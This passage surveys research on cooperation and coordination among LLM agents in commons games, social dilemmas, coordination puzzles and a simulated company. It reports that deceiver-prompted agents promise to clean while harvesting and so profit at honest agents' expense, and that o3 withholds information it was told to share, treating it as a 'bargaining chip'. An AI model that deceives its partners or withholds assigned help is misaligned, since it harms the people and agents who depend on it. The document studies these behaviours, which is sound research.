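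One reason may be that a catch limit suited to a full lake is too high for a depleted one. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues reproduce, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposes a limit of 10 tons each after a GPT-4o-mini agent catches 20. If the other four agents had caught 10 tons each that month, the remaining 40 tons would have grown to 80. If all five then caught 10 tons each month, the stock would fall to 60, then to 20, and run out in the fourth month.

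Each agent would earn 36 tons on average along this path. The GPT-4-turbo groups earned 32.3, so something like this may have happened to them. To save the lake, the agents would have had to limit themselves to 8 tons each in the second month, or less for the stock to recover. To respond successfully to a disruption, a group therefore has to change its old rule as well as rein in the greedy member.

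### A shrinking lake

Piatti and colleagues suggested a sudden drop in the resource as a future experiment. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested a slower version, in which the amount of fish the lake can hold declines during the game. Each of the five agents needs 7 units per round. An agent that catches less has to use its savings, and if they run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

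In some runs, the agents could also make laws. An agent could write a short Python program that changed catch limits, moved savings between members, used a common treasury or removed a member from the group. The simulation first tried each law on a copy of the game and showed voters the effects. Laws that won a majority then ran automatically in every later round.

The study used eight models from four developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3. Each condition had 40 runs, five per model. The table shows how often groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

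| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed to feed five agents | Nobody starves, no laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The middle row is the most useful test of resilience because five agents could survive there. The lake supplies an average of 35 units per round over the whole game, exactly what the group needs, so agents have to save during the good rounds for later. Only two of 40 groups managed this, with or without laws.

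A run counts as a failure in these figures if even one agent dies, but the share of runs with at least one agent still active after 12 rounds dropped similarly. Without laws, that share was 72.5 percent with a stable lake and 20.0 percent when capacity fell to 65. With laws, it was 85.0 and 22.5 percent. Most groups therefore lost the lake or every member when capacity fell.

It is uncertain whether laws help in the stable lake. The increase from 52.5 to 75.0 percent is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons (p = 0.211).

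### Why agents vote down laws that could save the group

At a final capacity of 56, a healthy lake can feed exactly four agents. Unless the group has savings, it must remove a member or let someone starve. Agents understood that they could remove a member, since they wrote laws to do so, but they rarely passed those laws.

Across the three lakes, laws that would remove a named member made up 16.9 percent of proposals. Only 1.6 percent of those laws passed, compared with 35.4 percent of catch limits. Self-interest explains part of the difference. When a Qwen 3.5 122B agent wrote a general removal rule and the preview showed who it would affect, the agent voted for the rule 85 percent of the time if it removed someone else and 3 percent of the time if it removed the agent itself.

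Yet the agents who would have stayed also mostly voted against removal. At the lowest capacity, they supported such laws 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent among those facing removal. Many of the laws would also have removed more agents than was necessary to keep the lake healthy. Of the 118 laws that named the agents to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two at once. Only one of those 91 passed, and it removed four agents, including its author.

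Rehm then took one law from a run and changed when the removal would happen. Voters approved it 8.3 percent of the time when the preview named a member who would leave immediately, but 54.7 percent when the removal would come only in a later crisis. The delay mattered more than the missing name, since in a follow-up, an immediate removal that didn't name anyone still passed only 15.0 percent of the time.

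In the delayed version, two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had noticed it. Rehm concludes that the form of the choice matters more than the harm. But a delayed removal is also a milder law, because the crisis might never come. Voters could reasonably accept it as an emergency measure and still refuse to expel someone today.

The agents' willingness to accept removal also depended heavily on the prompt. Under severe scarcity, they accepted it 34 percent of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Describing the agents as selfish or self-sacrificing by nature would therefore be misleading.

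Three changes at the lowest capacity show that voting was only part of the problem:

| Condition | Nobody starves | Laws passed per run | Overfishing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 3.73 | 57.7 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 10.62 | 35.0 |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% | 3.27 | 48.6 |
| Treasury starts with 100 units | 27.5% | not given | 57.3 |

When one agent could pass laws alone, every removal law took effect, yet 34 of 40 groups still failed. A healthy lake at this capacity falls 7 units short per round, so the treasury's 100 units could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. But 29 of 40 groups with the treasury still failed because they overfished about as much as before.

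Extended reasoning, which lets a model think at length before proposing laws and making decisions, reduced overfishing and led to more laws. Groups with extended reasoning succeeded as often as groups with a treasury, but all eleven successful groups with extended reasoning removed members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five. Many people would regard keeping all the members as a much better outcome.

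The timing of removals may also matter. All seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 finished without starvation, compared with only one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. This doesn't prove that early removal prevented starvation, because healthier groups may have found it easier to act early.

### Scarcity without talk

*Draining the Energy Commons* describes a simpler pressure, a resource that renews slightly too slowly from the start. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 act as households that produce and use electricity. Each household is 2.75 kWh short per round, or 11 kWh across the group, and can draw on a shared reserve.

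The prompt instructs the agents to keep their own power supply running and warns that heavy use can reduce what the reserve provides later. The agents can't talk or see what the others take, but they can see the reserve's level and expected inflow.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it refills fastest. The experiment varied only the speed of refilling. In the table, a score of 0 means the reserve stayed at or above the half-full level, and a score of 0.5 means it was 50 percent below that level on average.

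| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could meet the group's needs. When it refilled at the slowest rate, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The group used 1.83 kWh more than the reserve could replace, or about 0.46 kWh per household. Each household used 10 kWh a night, so cutting demand by less than 5 percent would have kept the reserve from running down.

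Self-interest alone can't explain the failure. *Draining the Energy Commons* calculates what selfish but forward-looking households would do. They preserve the reserve if they value service in the next round at 94 percent or more of service now, but at 90 percent they drain it about as badly as the agents did. The agents may have cared too little about the future, but misunderstanding how the reserve refills or failing to coordinate could produce the same result.

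This also illustrates why a human baseline matters. In Janssen and colleagues' token-harvesting game, people did badly when they couldn't talk or punish one another, so four people managing this energy reserve without talking might well have emptied it too.

### Hundreds of agents

Running a model for every decision becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this expense by having each model describe a strategy once and then turn it into code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a commons game. The researchers asked for a strategy that served the group in half the prompts and a selfish one in the other half.

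The strategies then played for 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256. The only information they received about the previous round was how many members had cooperated, not which ones. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups largely stopped cooperating once the share of group-minded strategies fell to about 40 percent. Gemini's groups were more robust in that game but did badly in a large commons, where 64 members achieved only about half of the possible welfare even when all of them had group-minded strategies.

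Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy both the model and the type of prompt from users whose agents earned more. The table shows the group's welfare near the end of the simulation, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible result) to 100 percent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 57% | 23% |
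| Commons | 91% | 15% |

Small groups have an advantage because cooperators can end up together by luck. If half of all users choose group-minded strategies, a cooperator in a group of four has a one in eight chance of being with three other cooperators. Such a group does very well, and others copy it. In a group of 64, the chance that everyone else is a cooperator is practically zero.

But players in the public goods game also had less incentive to contribute as the group grew. A player got back half of each unit they contributed in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The drop from 65 to 4 percent therefore reflects both the larger group and the weaker incentive. People would face the same incentive, so the result doesn't show that LLM agents are unusually bad at cooperating in large groups.

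### Changing partners, contracts and mediators

Changing partners can also disrupt cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models were told to maximise their own points.

The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, under several arrangements. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

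| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, no help | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their recent moves | 0.32 |
| New partners each round, with a record that also covers their past partners | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Changing partners cut the payoff by almost half, even though the agents could see how each new partner had recently behaved. Giving the agents more information about past partners made things worse. In theory, a player can use this information to tell whether someone defected out of greed or to punish a defector, but the models did not use it well. When partners changed, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet.

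A contract solves the problem by changing the payoffs. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must transfer 2 to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then gets more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

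A mediator chooses moves for the players who delegate to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so a player can delegate without risking exploitation. The agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on them, so they had to recognise a good arrangement as well as follow it. But the program enforced the winning arrangement, and enforcement may be the hardest part in real life.

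Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which better-earning models become more common. The average payoff rose to at least 0.99 with repeated play, a mediator or a contract, but fell to 0.02 without any such arrangement. Competition destroyed cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups, but it doesn't always do so, because it favours whatever earns more and these arrangements make cooperation earn more.

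### Random errors

A mistaken defection can disrupt cooperation even when both players intend to cooperate. If both play tit-for-tat, one mistake makes the partner defect in the next round, which makes the first player defect in the round after that, and so on. Another mistake can leave both players defecting. In a long game with random errors, each of the four possible outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the players average 2.25 points per round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

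In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for this game and reversed 10 percent of moves at random. Without reversals, both models' cooperative strategies earned about 3 points per round against their own kind. With reversals, GPT-4o's earned 2.62 and Claude's earned 2.07, which was less than tit-for-tat earned. Two players who always tried to cooperate would have earned 2.89 each.

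Claude's weakness depended partly on the prompt. When the prompt had Claude first plan for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapt the plan to the game, its cooperative strategies earned 2.51 in games with errors. The realistic situation may have made it easier to treat a defection as a possible accident.

Talking can also help players identify accidents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (November 2026) had copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B, play 30 rounds with the same 10 percent error rate. Some agents were prompted neutrally to maximise their payoff, others to be benevolent, and others to deceive their opponents. In half the games, each player could send a one-sentence message every round.

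Messages raised the neutral type's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22, but recovery was still slow. If two agents each returned with a probability of 0.22 and decided independently, both would do so in the same round only about 5 percent of the time. Messages can make a joint return more likely by helping the agents coordinate. In one game, two agents agreed to resume cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, and they mostly kept to the agreement until the end.

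The same channel helped deceivers in a four-player game set in a shared orchard. Agents could either harvest apples or clean up pollution, which earned them nothing but kept the apples growing. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the other three agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. Deceivers had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested.

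The group's total payoff nevertheless rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so the messages would have looked like a success if only the total had been measured. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with a liar, but a player in the shared orchard who stops cleaning punishes the honest members too.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models seem to do better when conditions are stable. Claude 3 Haiku never got past the first month of GovSim in 2024. In 72.5 percent of Rehm's runs with a stable lake and no laws, at least one agent was still active at the end, even though several of the eight models were small. The comparison is rough because Rehm's agents needed a minimum catch and could starve. When the lake shrank, the 72.5 percent fell to 20 percent, so being able to manage a stable resource did not make groups resilient.

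More reasoning helps in some cases. It raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent in Rehm's most severe condition. In the energy commons, it cut Gemini's average shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's rose slightly from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's barely rose. Those two increases could be due to chance, but they are not evidence that more reasoning would have saved the reserve.

CoopEval gives the clearest comparison of older and newer models because both played the same games under the same instructions. In single-round games, GPT-4o chose the cooperative action about half the time, except in the public goods game, while the newer models almost always defected. With a mediator, GPT-4o earned 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2 and about 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models were better at identifying when cooperation served their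 own interests, and they cooperated less often when it didn't.

These results come mostly from small or inexpensive models and from larger models released in 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may plan far enough ahead to save before a lake shrinks or to reduce demand before a reserve runs out. But extra reasoning has not helped consistently, so it is unsafe to assume that they would.

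## Weaker coordination as an explanation

A group can fail to reach a goal that all its members share. For example, two people who meet in a doorway may both step to the same side when both want to get past. Agents that empty an orchard may likewise be aiming for a good joint result but failing to coordinate their actions. That would explain why GPT-4 groups did better in the orchard when they could exchange messages.

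Social dilemmas are poorly suited to testing this explanation, because greed and poor coordination can both deplete a shared resource. A cleaner test removes the conflict of interest by making every player win or lose with the group, so that no player can gain at the group's expense.

### A game with nothing to gain from defecting

*Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced such a game, called Group Binary Search. A computer picks a whole number from 51 to 100. Each player submits a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others or seeing their numbers, and the group wins when the numbers add up to the target. After each round, everyone gets the same feedback, either the direction of the error ("too low") or its direction and exact size ("too low by 17"). Eighteen groups of 2 to 17 people played ten games each, alternating between the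 two kinds of feedback.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, gave the same targets and group sizes to four models, with each group made up of copies of one model. The agents kept a record of all their earlier games. In one condition they answered at once, and in another they reasoned step by step first. The table shows the share of games solved within 15 rounds, with the models' results taken from the step-by-step condition.

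| Players | 2–3 players, exact error | 2–3 players, direction only | 4–7 players, exact error | 4–7 players, direction only | 10–17 players, exact error | 10–17 players, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% |
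| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.3% | 88.6% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 47.7% | 95.5% | 4.0% | 76.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that LLM groups generally did worse than people, but the result depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 solved at least as many games as people in five of the six columns. People's clearest advantage was speed when feedback was exact. They needed an average of 4.3 rounds in the smallest groups and 11.1 in the largest, and no model was as fast at either size.

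With direction-only feedback, the human baseline is uncertain. Maini and colleagues report that people in the smallest groups needed 9.3 rounds on average, more than any model. Roberts and Goldstone had reported 6.8 rounds for the same groups. By that figure, the two DeepSeek models were about level with people and the other models were slower. DeepSeek-V3's lead in medium-sized groups is more certain. It needed 7.6 rounds, while people needed 10.8 according to Maini and colleagues and 9.8 according to Roberts and Goldstone.

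When given the exact error, people solved more games, but the share of medium-sized games that Llama 3.3 solved fell from 76 percent to 4 percent.

### When everyone corrects the whole error

Suppose the target is 75 and three players each start with 20. The total is 60, so each player reasons that the group needs 15 more and adds 15.

| Round | Each player's number | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
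| 1 | 20 | 60 | Too low by 15 |
| 2 | 35 | 105 | Too high by 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | Too low by 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | Too high by 75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Too low by 75 |
| 6 | 50 | 150 | Too high by 75 |

From round 4 until the game ends, the total jumps between 0 and 150, and only the limits of 0 and 50 on each player's choice stop the swings from growing. Each player's correction would have been exactly right if the other two had repeated their previous choices.

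In general, if n players each correct a fraction c of the error, then

new error = old error × (1 − n × c)

If three players each correct for the full error, the error doubles and changes sign. If each corrects for a third of it, they hit the target in one step. Some models did better when feedback gave only the direction of the error, possibly because they had no exact figure to overcorrect by.

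Maini and colleagues measured how strongly groups reacted to errors by fitting a line relating the change in a group's total to the error before it. A slope of −1 means the group corrected the error exactly. Human groups averaged −0.767, so they corrected too little, while model groups averaged −1.386, so they corrected too much. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the model's slope was steeper than that of human groups of the same size.

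Those averages can't fully explain the failures, because a group could converge with either. People's average slope leaves 23 percent of the error after each round. The models' average overshoots the target by 39 percent of the error, so an error of 30 would shrink to about 12 and then to 4 or 5. Llama 3.3 would converge much more slowly. With step-by-step reasoning, its slope in small groups was −1.864, so an error of 30 would still be about 7 after ten rounds.

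A mild reaction does not guarantee success either. When DeepSeek-V3 answered at once in the largest groups, its slope was −0.517, milder than people's −0.663, but it solved only one of 20 games.

Many small groups that failed came very close. When DeepSeek-V3 answered immediately and failed a small-group game with exact feedback, the final total was off by only 1.2 on average. Two players who are one short can both add 1, end up one over, both subtract 1, and repeat this until time runs out. Two players who always choose the same number can never reach an odd total, so one has to keep its number while the other changes.

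### People settle down and agents keep moving

People learned to stick with a number. In the larger human groups, fewer and fewer players changed their numbers as the total approached the target. In games with exact feedback, 4 percent of players in small groups, 12 percent in medium groups and 19 percent in large groups kept one number for the entire game. No LLM agent did this. Agents often changed their numbers in nearly every round at first, and most still switched far more often than people did at the end.

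A player who never moves leaves the others with an easier problem. Roberts and Goldstone found that large groups solved the game faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. People rarely split the error equally, which is the textbook solution. Even when the error divided evenly, only 15 percent of players in small groups and none in large groups did so.

Roberts and Goldstone reproduced human performance with a much simpler rule. Their simulated players kept the same step size until the feedback flipped, for example from "too low" to "too high", and then took smaller steps. With direction-only feedback, groups of these players needed 10.3 rounds on average, and human groups needed 10.5. Coordinating well in this game therefore doesn't require a player to work out what the others are thinking.

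People also improved with practice. They needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when feedback gave only the direction of the error, and 0.57 fewer when it gave the exact error. No model clearly improved, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, when it reasoned step by step, took 0.89 more rounds with each successive game under exact feedback. Some of the flat results are uninformative because a group that fails every game scores 15 rounds each time, even if its play is improving.

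But there was room to improve. Before the tenth game of a two-player session, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus calculated that half the average target was about 38. It then chose 25, because it had opened every earlier game with 25. If both players open with 25, the total is 50, one below the lowest possible target.

### Training a model to stay put

Telling agents to coordinate better mostly failed. Maini and colleagues advised agents to develop a consistent role, different from everyone else's, and to react less when others seemed to be overreacting. They also gave agents the group's total. The average time to a solution rose in five of six comparisons. Copies of a model that read the same advice may all pick the same role instead of different ones.

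Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had more success in changing how agents coordinated. Riedl gave each GPT-4.1 agent in groups of ten a different persona and told it to think about what the others might do. The agents then took on stable, complementary roles, perhaps because the personas made otherwise identical agents different from one another.

Differences between agents aren't enough on their own, though. When Maini and colleagues mixed models within a group, the groups solved 14 percent of small games with exact feedback and none of the larger ones. Agents that react differently can still keep overshooting if they all keep moving.

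Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to switch less. The model got a positive reward only when it repeated its previous number and gave a reason that another model judged coherent. It got no reward for solving the game. The probability of repeating a number rose from near 0 to near 100 percent during training.

Group success peaked in between. Versions from the middle of training often solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than the original model or the fully trained one. A simplified example shows why. Suppose three players are off target, and any player who moves corrects the whole error. The group succeeds only if exactly one of them moves. If each moves with probability m, the chance of that is

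3 × m × (1 − m)²

This is zero if everyone always moves or nobody does, and it peaks at 44 percent when m is one third.

The training experiment is the best evidence that constant switching causes some of the failures, since the comparisons between people and models show only a correlation between switching and failure. The evidence is still limited, with 15 games per result and one small model. A fixed tendency to stay put also differs from how people behaved, since they switched less as they got closer.

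All the models in this experiment are old by late 2026, and three of the four are not specialised reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which reasons at length, had fairly human-like success rates but still switched much more than people did. A newer model might therefore match human results without coordinating the way people do.

### Failing to take turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found a different coordination failure in GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two activities. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise both get nothing. People who play repeatedly often take turns, which earns each of them an average of 8.5 points per round.

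Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two players' favourite options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5 points. Changing the labels, the order of the options, the cover story or the payoffs didn't fix this.

GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't use its predictions when choosing its own. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 on, and from round 3 on when it was only watching the game. When they asked it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it took turns from round 5 on.

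The same prompt also helped GPT-4 coordinate with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of each of two games with GPT-4, without telling them whether their partner was human. In the Battle of the Sexes, pairs matched more often and people scored higher when GPT-4 predicted their move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change. No one played with another person, so the experiment measures the prompt's effect but not any gap between people and GPT-4.

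The payoffs suggest that GPT-4's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is not another coordination failure, although it is sometimes cited as one. If its partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points per round, and defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 10. Over the nine remaining rounds, GPT-4 therefore earned 90 points by defecting, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating, although the pair earned less in total.

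GPT-4 also defected throughout when the prompt revealed in advance that the partner would defect only once. It started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. Its unforgiving play here looks like self-interest or a habit that a sentence in the prompt could change, though such play could still ruin cooperation with a partner who retaliates.

### Identical agents and the symmetry trap

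Predicting the other player's move works well when the players are different, but less well when they are copies of the same model. Suppose two copies each have to pick up a different ball. Each predicts that the other will take the red one, so both go for the blue one and collide. If each then predicts that the other will take the blue one, they collide again on red.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this the symmetry trap. They tested it with two agents, eight targets, ten steps and no messages. In one version, an agent gets a target only if the other agent chooses a different one. In another, both have to choose the same target at the same time. A third mixes the two.

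Randomness helps copies separate, but only up to a point. If both agents choose from eight targets with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight. To clear all the targets in the minimum four steps, they have to avoid a collision with eight, six, four and two targets left. The chance of that is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

The ten-step limit leaves room for some collisions. But randomness also makes agents miss each other when they need to meet.

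In Yuan and colleagues' solution, each agent has a public label, "Leader" or "Follower", and is prompted to work out from the scene whether the team should split up, meet or take turns. Both agents can then arrive at the same plan, and the label determines who does which part. The next table shows how often teams of Qwen3.5-35B agents took all eight targets.

| Way of reasoning | Agents must split up | Agents must meet | Both kinds of target |
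|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the other agent, then choose | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Work out a shared plan from the scene and labels | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Without the label, the third method succeeded in only 12.7 percent of games where agents had to split up. But the agents in the first two rows had labels too, so a label is of little use to agents that don't base a plan on it.

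The new prompt also helped in the GovSim commons, where groups lasted for 85 percent of the 12 months on average, up from 32 percent when agents predicted one another. The symmetry trap does not explain that improvement well, because identical agents can preserve the lake by all taking the same modest share. The prompt also stated that whatever one agent takes is lost to the others and instructed agents to divide such a resource into shares, which is a large part of the solution to a commons problem.

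The same objection applies to the orchard, where reasoning alike should make it easier for all the agents to leave the last apple. Identical reasoning is more likely to hurt when agents need to do different jobs, such as guarding different trees. It can also make a whole group fail together, as when nearly all the Qwen agents skipped their last payment in the collective-risk game.

Yuan and colleagues did not include human players, but their results suggest that part of any coordination gap between people and agents may come from using the same model for every agent. When they replaced one Qwen agent with a similarly capable model from another family, success with the predict-first method rose from 71 to 84 percent across the three versions.

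### Unable or unwilling?

The main rival explanation is that agents could coordinate but don't help each other. This fits poorly with Group Binary Search, where agents have nothing to withhold. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this explanation in a setting where agents can coordinate easily and lose nothing by helping.

Ten agents, all copies of one model, work in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A directory lists who has what. Agents can request and send information without limit, and senders keep their own copy. The agents have instructions to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. An agent earns revenue only for the tasks it hands in, so it neither gains nor loses revenue by sending information. A simple program that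 always requests information, sends it and hands in finished work completes 204 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out where agents fell short. To test cooperation, they had a program make all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send what others needed. To test competence, they had the program answer all the requests, so the agents had to ask for the right things and submit their tasks. The scores are percentages of the 204 tasks.

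| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests cooperation) | Sending automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
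| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly when no part of the task was automated, but for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent what others needed but was poor at asking for information and finishing tasks, while o3 was almost perfect when sending was automated. GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both.

The agents' private notes support the idea that o3 was unwilling to help. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first in 39.3 percent of o3's notes. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. Withholding earned nothing in this game, so ordinary self-interest doesn't quite explain o3's behaviour. It may have carried over a bargaining strategy from situations where information can be traded.

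The evidence that o3-mini was uncooperative is weaker. It completed far fewer tasks when the program made its requests than when it made them itself, although automation should have made the work easier. Only 0.1 percent of its notes contained the same kind of language. It still answered 76.5 percent of requests, but the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95.4 to 60.7 percent. The large number of automatic requests may have distracted it from its own work. If so, the test counted a competence problem as a lack of cooperation.

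Yadav and colleagues also paid agents a small bonus for each piece of information they sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks, as expected if it had been withholding information. GPT-5-mini gained more from a three-line instruction to request information, send it and hand in tasks (99 percent) than from the bonus (75 percent), so some of its apparent unwillingness may have been uncertainty about how to cooperate. Hiding the other agents' earnings and some other records raised its output by 49 percent, so seeing them may have made the task look like a contest.

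Yadav and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show whether people would have shared more. But their method could help explain the orchard result. Researchers could place one agent among scripted players that never take a tree's last apple. If the agent still took the last apple, poor coordination would not be the reason.

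## Weaker grounding as an explanation

An agent that takes a tree's last apple may not know that it is the last, or that the tree will die without it. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues conclude that LLM agents need better grounding, but the term covers two different abilities. Environmental grounding is the ability to connect words or plans to the state and rules of the surroundings. Conversational grounding is the ability to establish mutual understanding with other speakers by asking questions, confirming what was meant and repairing misunderstandings.

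An agent can understand its environment without understanding its partner, or the reverse. It might know how many apples each tree has but not notice that its partner means a different tree by "the one on the left". Or two agents might agree to spare a tree without knowing that it is already dead.

### How the orchard becomes text

People in the 2025 experiment watched the part of the orchard around their player on a live screen. For the GPT-4 agents, a program turned the same local view into a text map, then into a short description of whatever seemed important. If that description left out how many apples a tree had, the agent couldn't look again. The paper's main text doesn't report how often the descriptions were accurate.

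The work this leaves to the agent is easier to see in the research group's 2024 version, which lists the ten nearest objects with their coordinates. In one sample prompt from Mosquera and colleagues, the agent stands at row 10, column 20, with an apple at row 9, column 20 and bare grass at row 8, column 20. Both belong to tree 6, but the agent can't tell from these two sentences whether tree 6 has any other apples. A separate sentence gives the number in view, but a full tree has enough apples to fill the list and push that sentence out.

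Coordinates also require arithmetic. Bare grass survives only if there is an apple within a distance of 2. An apple one row and two columns away is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 tiles away, which is too far. A person can roughly see this on a screen, but the agent has to calculate it. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) gave its models relative distances instead, on the assumption that coordinates would test smaller models' spatial reasoning rather than their decisions.

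The rules may also have been clearer to people. The experimenters told them that a tree disappears for good if someone takes its last apple. The 2024 agents read only that apples grow on grass and that grass disappears when no apple is close enough. They had to combine these facts to see why they should leave the last apple. The main text of the 2025 paper doesn't give its agents' instructions. If they matched the 2024 instructions, those agents also had to work out the most important rule, which people knew from the start.

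### What "cooperative" meant in 2024

Mosquera and colleagues also tested whether agents could translate a general instruction into suitable behaviour. Groups of three agents played ten games in each condition, using GPT-4 to choose actions and GPT-3.5 for most other steps. Some were told to be cooperative, some were told to be selfish, and some had no instructions about personality.

The agents without a personality collected the most apples, followed by the selfish ones. The cooperative agents collected the fewest, even when their prompt explained how to cooperate in this orchard. They also attacked least. A successful attack removed its target for five moves and was the only direct way to stop a player from stripping a tree. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the models equated cooperation with not attacking.

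That would be a failure of environmental grounding, because the agents relied on a word's everyday meaning instead of its meaning under the game's rules. But the evidence for this is a correlation across a few conditions. These games had no greedy bots, so it isn't obvious whom the cooperative agents should have attacked. Attacks may have raised earnings just by forcing players to pause while apples grew back.

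The agents' approach to last apples is stronger evidence. Mosquera and colleagues measured how often agents moved closer to a tree's last apple when it was the nearest apple to them. The proportion was similar across personalities. If the agents had understood what taking the apple would do, the cooperative ones should have held back more than the selfish ones. The measure is rough, though, since an agent can approach an apple without eating it, and some of these apples were outside the agent's view.

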